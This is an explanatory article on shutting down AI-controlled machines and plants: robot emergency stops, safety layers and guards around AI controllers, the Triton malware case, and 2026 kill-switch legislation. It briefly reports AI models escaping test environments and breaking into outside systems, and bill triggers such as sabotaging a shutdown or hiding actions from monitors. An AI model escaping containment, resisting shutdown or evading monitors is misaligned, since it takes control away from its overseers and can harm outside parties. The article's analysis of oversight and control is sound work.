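But kneeling takes time and depends on the balance software and sensors, which may be what has failed. An industrial arm's emergency stop is trustworthy because it bypasses the program, whereas a humanoid's controlled stop needs at least some of its program to work. Engineers could limit this dependence by using a small, conventional balance program to lower the robot and running it on its own computer, separate from the AI that decides what to pick up. A timer would still cut the power if the program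 failed, and the robot would then fall. People would have to stay out of the area where it could land, unless engineers could show that such a failure was rare enough or the fall gentle enough.

European law does not resolve the dilemma. The European Union requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and requires machines to be stable enough not to fall. A machine is exempt from the emergency stop requirement if a stop would not lessen the risk. A humanoid's manufacturer could hardly rely on this exemption, because the robot's arms can hurt someone even when it is standing steadily.

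Putting the upper body on a wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem because the robot stays upright without power. It cannot climb stairs or step over a pallet, but on a flat factory floor, resembling a human worker is not a good enough reason to give a robot legs.

#### Standards for robots that balance

In 2025 ISO was developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The phrase covers legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. ISO 10218 was written mainly for arms on a fixed or stable base, so it gives little guidance on machines that can fall over.

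A 2025 report by an IEEE study group on humanoids identified stability as one of the main gaps in existing standards and called for agreed measurements and tests. A useful test would involve pressing the emergency stop while the robot is walking, turning on one foot or lifting its heaviest load, and recording how long it takes to come to rest and how far any part of it travels. Manufacturers could then put measured values into the distance formula. Testing the robot while it stands still with empty hands would greatly understate the stopping time and distance.

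#### The lawsuit against Figure

Figure, a Californian company, makes humanoid robots that have loaded metal parts at a BMW factory. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. The lawsuit accused Figure of dropping work on the robot's emergency stop and of weakening a safety plan after showing it to investors. Gruendel also alleged that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep into a steel refrigerator door.

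A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the allegations "falsehoods" and said Figure would discredit them in court. Gruendel was in a position to know about the safety work, but both sides have a financial interest in their accounts. Project records and impact tests would be better evidence than either account. If Figure did drop the work, the risk depends on what replaced it. A company might reasonably replace a button that makes its robot collapse with a controlled stop, but abandoning the button without a replacement would leave a bystander with no reliable way to intervene.

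#### Trials at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz has been trialling Apollo, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik. The results that matter for workers' safety differ from those that matter for production in any such trial.

A humanoid robot's success rate at a task does not measure how often it endangers people. Packing car parts correctly 96% of the time might be acceptable, since a worker can pick up a dropped part. But a robot could fail often without endangering anyone, or pack every part correctly while swinging its elbow through the space where a worker stands. Before letting people work beside the robot, a factory would need to know its longest stopping time with a full load, whether it stays upright when the power goes off, and who may restart it afterwards.

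## AI and safety controllers in industrial plants

Stopping part of a chemical plant can make it more dangerous, just as a two-legged robot may fall when its power goes off. Some reactions give off heat, so if the cooling stops, the mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and builds up pressure. A data centre has a milder version of this problem, because its servers keep producing heat even when nothing is controlling the cooling.

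An emergency stop suits a single factory machine, but operators of a continuous process who lose confidence in an AI controller usually have to replace it while the process runs. They can often do this safely because engineers have always expected ordinary controllers to fail and have installed other protections for when they do.

### The layers of protection

A heated vessel in a plant might normally run at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The pressures in this example are invented. An ordinary control system reads the pressure and adjusts valves to keep it near 10 bar. Most such systems use PID control, which calculates each correction from the size of the deviation, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, an alarm alerts an operator, who has a few minutes to find the cause. At 14 bar, a safety controller with its own sensors and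 valves shuts off the heat and the feed. At 16 bar, the pressure pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which needs no computer or electricity.

Suppose the ordinary control fails dangerously once in 10 years, the operator misses one alarm in 10, and the safety controller and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel exceeds its pressure limit once in a million years (10 × 10 × 100 × 100). Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an intruder disables the control system, the alarms and the safety controller together and drives up the pressure. Only the relief valve is left, so the vessel exceeds its limit this way once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as through accidental failures.

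Alarms can be a weak layer of protection because they depend on a person's attention. The Petromidia refinery in Romania used to generate more than 2 million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. At that rate, the refinery could hardly have relied on anyone noticing an important alarm. An industry guideline recommends at most one alarm every ten minutes for each operator in steady operation. Engineers used monitoring software to find needless alarms and cut the total to under 50,000 a month, which would still require about 12 operators under the guideline.

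### Where companies put AI

Some industrial AI cannot control plant equipment. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, October 2026) reported that Aligned Data Centers was installing a "read-only" system that looks for early signs of faults and advises staff. If the system fails, staff lose some information but the cooling continues.

Other AI is meant to warn operators before the plant's alarms do. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are testing such a system at a Texas refinery, on a unit that uses heat to break down heavy oil residue. It has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. The extra time could be valuable, but five events are too few to judge the system, and operators will stop trusting it if many of its warnings are false.

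AI can also recommend settings. At its plants in Marl and Antwerp, the German chemical company Evonik Oxeno uses models that suggest operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the suggestions before they adjust anything. In one process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6%. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the company is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically. Operator review would then no longer protect the plant from a bad recommendation, so the company would need other limits.

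### Google's data centres

Google made the same change between 2016 and 2018. It first used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version controlled the cooling directly.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of cooling settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded settings with overly uncertain predictions and those that broke the operators' limits, chose the most efficient of the rest and sent them from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checked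 them against its own limits before applying them.

Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and conventional rules stored on site then took over the cooling. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched to a neutral state automatically. Google made these transfers gradual. If the AI has set a pump to 60% of its speed and the conventional rules call for 80%, a sudden jump could disturb the whole cooling system, so the rules should start at 60% and raise the speed slowly.

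Nine months after launch, the cooling was about 30% more efficient than before AI control, up from 12% at launch. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings for safety. This probably also made it easier to return to conventional control, since the equipment was never far from conditions the old rules could handle.

Limits on settings are easier to guarantee than limits on results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains this using a later trial, in which Google's partner Trane Technologies let AI control the cooling of two commercial buildings. The software can guarantee that it will never set a valve above 70%, but it can only predict whether a room will stay below 25°C. The trial's designers therefore added a safety margin to the predictions and returned control to Trane's existing controller when no safe action remained.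 The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The survey does not treat Google's data centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have used a different kind of predictive control.

### Present systems for cooling servers

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a controller trained on past records from a large commercial data centre. The controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each cooling unit, or 22 settings for a room with 11 units. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy use by 14–21% and broke no safety or operating limits.

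The score that the controller learns to maximise includes a penalty for warm air at each sensor, proportional to ln(1 + *e*^(*T* − *L*)), where *T* is the temperature and *L* the limit. This logarithm is about 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5 at five degrees above it. Training therefore discourages overheating but does not rule it out, and a controller could in principle let the temperature briefly exceed the limit to save a lot of fan power. Only a separate check, such as the one Google ran at each site, can strictly enforce the limit.

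A more direct successor to Google's system comes from Phaidra, an American company that Jim Gao co-founded after leaving DeepMind. Its AI sends target settings to the units that pump coolant to AI chips. When thousands of chips start work together, their power use can jump to the maximum within seconds, but a conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's system responds to the power reading instead, in under ten seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), this reduced temperature spikes by 75–80% in live tests, and the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system throughout its liquid-cooled data centres.

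These figures come from the supplier itself, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported energy savings may be a poor guide to savings at another site. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (April 2026) describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage.

Phaidra also expects steadier temperatures to let data centres use warmer cooling water, which saves energy. This would make the AI harder to switch off. Operators currently overcool their servers to cover the minutes that a conventional controller needs to react. A data centre without this margin would have to cool its water or reduce the computing load before returning to conventional control. If it did neither, the chips would slow themselves down, which would give customers less computing but probably protect the equipment from damage.

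### Two valves at a chemical plant

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a reinforcement learning system ran part of JSR's chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 840 consecutive hours. The system, supplied by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, controlled two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. This column extracts butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The system had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, even when rain or snow suddenly cooled the equipment.

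This AI set the valve positions itself, whereas many AI systems give a target to a conventional controller. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies first trained it on a simulated plant and compared its decisions with past operating records. Operators then entered its suggestions by hand before the companies connected it to the plant's control system. The emergency shutdown equipment and the existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI failed.

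The products met the required standards, and operators had to do little more than watch. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, had officially adopted the AI after the system had controlled the column for almost a year. The AI is still in use and keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level.

Staff at the plant said they weren't worried about the trial because they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal" operation. But during the 35 days, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, so they could not easily tell a clever adjustment from a fault. A factory worker doesn't need permission to press an emergency stop, and an operator shouldn't need it to return a column to ordinary control, especially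 if the manager might be unreachable.

Normal operation also meant something different at JSR than at Google. JSR had chosen these valves because neither PID control nor more advanced conventional software could manage them. When the AI is off, the fallback is a skilled operator who adjusts the valves by hand. This is a heavy workload, and the staff say that a person cannot operate both valves at once.

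Operators may lose the skill of running the valves by hand as the AI does more of the work. JSR's head of production technology named an ageing workforce and a lack of replacements among the reasons for adopting AI. An operator who joins the plant in 2030 may never have run the column through a snowstorm. The plant could maintain the skill by scheduling shifts without the AI. Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use by 40%. If each of five crews ran the valves by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, the column would use about 4% more steam than under the AI alone. That seems a reasonable amount of extra steam to keep a working fallback.

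In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several AI agents were directly controlling a larger and more hazardous process, the removal of acid gases at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. These gases are typically carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous. The companies introduced the AI in three phases and connected it to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still apply. In early results, the process used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and needed much less manual intervention. Yokogawa (2025) does not describe how operators take over from the agents. As at Yokkaichi, operators who intervene less often also get less practice for when they have to take over.

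### When intruders reach the safety controller

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in March 2022 accuses a Russian government researcher of taking part. According to the indictment, the conspirators designed the software to keep the safety system from working while it appeared to operate normally. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice.

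The plant's protection worked because its designers had made the controllers shut down the process on detecting an internal fault. But the intruders had reached a layer that is supposed to keep working when every layer before it has failed. If the intruders' software had worked as intended, only the relief valves might have been left to control the next dangerous rise in pressure. A relief valve has no program to alter, but it protects only against excess pressure.

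The case involved no AI, but it is relevant to any plant that relies on a safety controller to contain one. The controller is independent of the AI only if someone who takes over the AI cannot also change the controller. Running them on separate computers is not enough if the same engineering workstation or password gives access to both. One protection is a key switch on the controller that a person at the plant must turn by hand. The controller accepts changes to the safety program only while the key is turned, and an alarm sounds for that whole time.

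The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 removed outside control in a different way. During a period of snow and cold, it hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers' only aim was destruction, and compared the attacks to arson. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had also been a target in December. It investigated that attack for more than three months.

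The wind and solar farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them as intended. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the attackers had corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of control devices at the sites. The electricity supply did not suffer that day, but if a fault elsewhere had forced the grid companies to reduce generation quickly, they would have had to send people to the farms or disconnect whole lines.

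Corrupted firmware can also permanently damage a device that does not verify its firmware, and then neither an update nor a rollback will help. Someone has to drive to each site with a replacement. With more than 30 sites affected at once, recovery time depends on how many spare devices the owners have and how many technicians can install them.

### The advice of nine security agencies

Less than four weeks before the Polish attack, nine security agencies published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work, with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

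CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends limiting active control by AI without a "human in the loop", because problems can grow before operators notice them. Taken strictly, this would discourage what Yokogawa and Phaidra do, since nobody approves each movement of a valve. A person could not usefully approve decisions that must take effect within ten seconds. But the guidance also suggests requiring a human to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. At Yokkaichi, for instance, the AI could work alone while the liquid stays within 5% of its target, and an operator could make the decision outside that range.

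The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide beforehand how poor the AI's results must be before they switch back, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Buyers should ask suppliers whether the equipment can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and should keep the ability to disable AI features themselves. A plant that followed this advice would be less exposed to the kind of remote manufacturer access that worried bus operators in Oslo.

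The guidance also favours sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the plant. This suits systems that only advise. An AI that controls valves from outside needs a connection to send commands into the plant, which an intruder might also use. Running the AI inside the plant avoids the outside connection but means the owner must maintain the computers and install updates.

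The advice on safety functions is that AI "such as LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because LLMs can produce plausible but false information. It does not clearly exclude other kinds of AI, such as a small model trained to recognise a dangerous vibration, and its examples of AI in industrial controllers include models that help maintain a safe state. However, it warns that AI may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure.

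This guidance is voluntary, so it does not legally prevent a company from connecting a language model to its safety controller, though other rules may.

### Simple guards and what they can detect

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the theoretical case for keeping AI behind simpler protections. Conventional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned software. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with "guards", simpler systems that engineers can understand and check.

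Testing cannot easily replace that understanding. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it has about a 50–50 chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. By this rule, the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi alone would justify only even odds of another 35 days without failure. The years of operation since are much better evidence, but still far less than the most critical systems need. The target for catastrophic aircraft failures is no more than about one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years.

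The same test gives stronger evidence of reliability when engineers understand the system. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Engineers can reach that confidence in a safety controller that compares a pressure reading with a fixed number, because its program is short.

Process plants suit this approach because instruments such as pressure gauges can measure many of their hazards directly, without having to recognise anything. The safety controller still covers only the hazards its designers thought of, so a pressure limit will not detect that the AI is slowly corroding a pipe by running it too hot. Limits set too close to normal operation will also make the controller shut the plant down needlessly, and restarting a chemical process can itself be risky.

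The approach works less well when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A guard that keeps a car from hitting a pedestrian must first detect the pedestrian, which in traffic usually requires machine learning. The same is true in a plant when the guard must detect a person lying in front of a driverless forklift. The guard then shares some weaknesses with the system it supervises. For example, if both were trained on similar images, both may fail in the same fog.

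Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards in sequence. Each guard that uses AI has a simpler one behind it, and the last is a conventional system that engineers fully understand. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend building the guards in different ways, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them all. In a car, the last guard might be a radar system that brakes for any solid object ahead. It could stop the car from hitting a child who steps out from behind a school bus, if there is still room to brake. But it would not make the car wait for the bus while the road ahead is clear, because that requires recognising the bus and its stop arm.

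## Laws that would require an off switch for AI

In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside computer systems. Politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London then called for the power to shut such models down. Most of their proposals address large models in data centres, and it is often unclear whether they would also apply to AI embedded in vehicles and factory equipment.

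The table compares five texts by which systems they cover, who may order a stop, what must happen first, and whether a replacement must be ready. Only the last two texts are law.

| Text | Systems covered | Who may order a stop | Trigger | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Very large models offered to outside users | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage, among others | Officials must consider requiring one |
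| California's recommendations | Large developers' models | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | None reported |
| British Commons amendment | Data centres and AI systems | Secretary of State | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | None reported |
| EU AI Act | "High-risk" uses and, separately, general-purpose models | National authorities or the European Commission | Breach of the rules or a risk to people | Backup plans are optional |
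| Montana's Right to Compute Act | AI controlling critical infrastructure | Nobody | None | Not required |

### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write a rule on shutdown capability. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also mentions throttling, which means slowing a model or giving it less computing power. The bill lists throttling among several milder measures that the department would only have to consider requiring.

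Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would stop the AI itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary would order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (its learned parameters), notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that just met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

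The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no such harm. They include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. This would let the government act before anyone is hurt, if it knows about the incident. But the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if a model is out of control.

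It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident most closely associated with it. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the disclosure probably influenced the bill's publicity more than its wording. The models broke in during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the bill excludes events in "structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended once the models left the controlled environment, but OpenAI could reply that they were still trying to complete it. Congress could settle this by extending the bill to any test that affects an outsider's systems.

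PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee in late August. It had not become law by early December.

### Whether the US bill would reach a car or a factory

Lieu told the BBC that AI was moving from answering questions to taking action, including "controlling transportation systems". The bill's definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously, so a car or robot could qualify. But the company behind it must also meet three conditions, which chatbot developers are much more likely to meet than carmakers.

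First, the computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at market prices. Second, the company must offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". Third, the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Waymo is a borderline case. It provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year. If the average fare were $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, Waymo would take in $520 million a year and just pass the revenue test. The cost of developing its driving system is harder for outsiders to establish. Passengers use the system through an app, but they receive a taxi ride, and a court might doubt that this is a "hosted service" in the bill's sense.

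A carmaker that sells vehicles with the software installed is further from the definition. A manufacturer that runs its own copy of a model on its factory robots and doesn't offer it to anyone else falls outside the definition. The model's developer might be covered because it also sells access to a hosted version, but the developer may have no connection to the factory's copy.

Homeland Security could change these definitions by rule every year, taking into account how companies deploy the technology and distribute the weights. It could therefore extend them to some embedded AI without a new law. This flexibility helps when the technology changes quickly, but a robot maker could not tell from the bill whether it would be covered two years later.

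Road crashes would also rarely meet the harm threshold. None of Waymo's recalls involved ten deaths. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, but the bill does not specify whether officials may add up deaths from separate crashes. A covered system that acted against its operator's instructions in "critical infrastructure" could qualify without any deaths, but only if it did so while pursuing an unintended goal. An AI controller that opened the wrong valve because of a bad sensor reading would be dangerous but would not fit that description well.

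This gap matters less for cars because regulators such as California's DMV can already suspend a driverless fleet. Factories and process plants have no equivalent official who can order an AI controller shut off within minutes.

The bill recognises that stopping an AI system can cause harm. When the department writes the rule, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. But it could still decide not to require a backup. The duty would fall on the AI company, which can offer its customers an older model but cannot ensure that a plant's operators stay practised at running the valves by hand.

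### California's order and its recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required technology companies to be able to turn off AI models they "directly control", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) puts it. That wording would probably have excluded a copy running in a customer's machine. Newsom worried that the bill would stifle innovation and objected that the smaller models it exempted could also be dangerous. The second objection applies strongly to embedded AI, since a model that cost less than $100 million to train could still injure someone if it controlled a forklift.

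On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that returned to the idea of an off switch for AI. The order did not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. One proposal, listed in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, was for independent organisations to keep checking that each developer's off switch works. That would be an improvement on a company's own assurance, because a shutdown procedure that once worked may fail after the company moves the model to new servers.

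The resulting report recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would make the emergency power much more useful.

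These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and any that pass will almost certainly go to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, instead of Newsom. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes plans for standards for training, developing and deploying models, but does not mention cars, robots or industrial plants.

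### Britain's refusal

In May 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before resuming.

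The exercises are the best part of the proposal. They could reveal that a hospital's appointment system runs in the same building as the dangerous model, or that the only person with the right password is away. They would be less helpful for embedded AI. Closing a data centre does not stop a robot that runs its model on board, and one that depends on the data centre may stop mid-task.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)).

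This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to stop a model hosted in Virginia, but a weaker one to having a switch for machines in Britain. A minister could stop delivery robots from operating in Leeds even if the same software kept running abroad, just as the Automated Vehicles Act will let ministers suspend a driverless vehicle's approval.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, makes the more practical objection that a large organisation may use thousands of models and connected services, so shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the original fault. It recommends knowing what each AI system can reach and being able to cut off that system alone. ThoughtSpot sells AI software to large organisations, but the advice is also sound for a factory, where a manager needs to disconnect one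 robot without stopping the ventilation.

A week before the power over data centres was rejected, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment on AI and cybersecurity. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere, have their models tested and impose sanctions if they refuse. Smith says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier because an energy company uses its model. That would bring the law closer to industrial AI than the rejected power would have, although inspecting a developer is very different from halting a machine.

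### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch for a particular machine. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate to the system, they must be able to disregard or override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Simply cutting the power to physical equipment would not meet this requirement where doing so would be dangerous.

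Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it does not affect robots already at work. A recall in the EU sense means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it, which is much stronger than an American vehicle recall. National authorities can order these measures and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. That deadline suits a defective product line but is far too slow when a machine is about to hurt someone, so the stop button is needed for those cases.

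Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but it does not require every provider to have them.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Machinery will get its corresponding requirements later, through the Machinery Regulation. Motor vehicles are largely outside the Act because they have their own approval laws, which therefore set the stopping rules for driverless cars sold in Europe. The Commission must adapt those laws to take account of the AI requirements.

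General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Article 55, which covers the riskiest of these models, requires continuing risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports but, as TechRadar points out, no off switch. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to use Article 93 to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

### What Montana's law finally required

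Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 addresses AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill would have required the organisation using the AI to be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also called for a fallback and regular tests, so that the facility could keep operating without the AI. Of the texts compared here, this one places the clearest duty on the people who run the equipment.

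The legislature removed those requirements. The final law requires the organisation to develop a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the AI, taking account of recognised guidance such as the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A sensible policy would probably include manual control, and some utilities will write one. But a water company could satisfy the law by writing a policy even if none of its staff could run the pumps by hand. The timing also weakens the protection, because a company should find out whether its pumps can run without the AI before the AI takes over.

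The law's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on the private use of computing. Descriptions of it as an off-switch law apply to the bill's first version, not the one that passed.

### How two Claude models went offline

The US government has already caused a large shutdown without these new powers. In June 2026, an export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to disable its Claude Mythos and Fable models for everyone, including American customers, although export controls normally restrict what people abroad can receive. Both models have since returned to service. Lieu later cited Mythos and Fable among the reasons for the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Nairametrics.

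Anthropic could do this because customers reached the models through its service. When someone uses a hosted model, their computer sends a request over the internet, and servers in a data centre run the model and send back the answer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is no single red button, since powerful models run across many computers. But every customer's request passes through systems that the developer controls. If those systems stop accepting requests, customers everywhere lose the service at about the same time, without having to install anything.

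A hosted model is also fairly easy to restore. The weights stay on the servers, so the company can start accepting requests again, perhaps from a few customers first. The AI Kill Switch Act would keep this possible by requiring companies to preserve the weights.

Closing a data centre does not stop a car that carries its own copy of the model, because the car does not rely on the data centre to respond to a red light. The developer has to send a command to each car, and each car has to accept it. Tesla's Autopilot recall showed how long that can take with privately owned cars. An order to disable a driving system could meet even more resistance, because owners would lose a function they had paid for. Someone who has copied the weights onto their own computer and removed the connection to the developer can ignore the order.

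Restarting a factory robot is also slower than restarting a hosted chatbot, because someone may need to check the robot's position and reset it manually.

Some machines combine the two arrangements. Suppose a warehouse robot gets instructions about which box to fetch from a hosted model, while a small onboard computer controls its wheels and brakes. A shutdown like the one in June would cut off those instructions immediately. Whether the robot then parked, waited in front of a fire exit or dropped a box would depend on the onboard program. If 1,000 warehouses used the same model, all of their robots would lose their instructions at once, much as Baidu's taxis stopped together in Wuhan. The developer could report to the government that the shutdown had fully succeeded without knowing what had happened in the warehouses.

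### Who should decide

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) consider it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Even supporters of such a power could fairly ask these questions. An official who waits for proof may act too late, while one who acts on a rumour may cut off thousands of businesses. A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes.

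Supporters answer that the alternative is to depend on companies' goodwill. Lieu argues that developers have no legal obligation to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and wants the government to have "clear authority and process". MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. In Britain, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI argues that a country is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders.

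The June shutdown partly supports their argument. The government could already get models switched off under US export-control law, which exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. A dedicated law could at least define the emergency, require a proportionate response and give the company a way to appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act does this to some extent. It requires a report to Congress after each order and lets the company petition the secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the company must obey the order while it petitions the secretary, and the petition fails if the secretary does not answer within five days.

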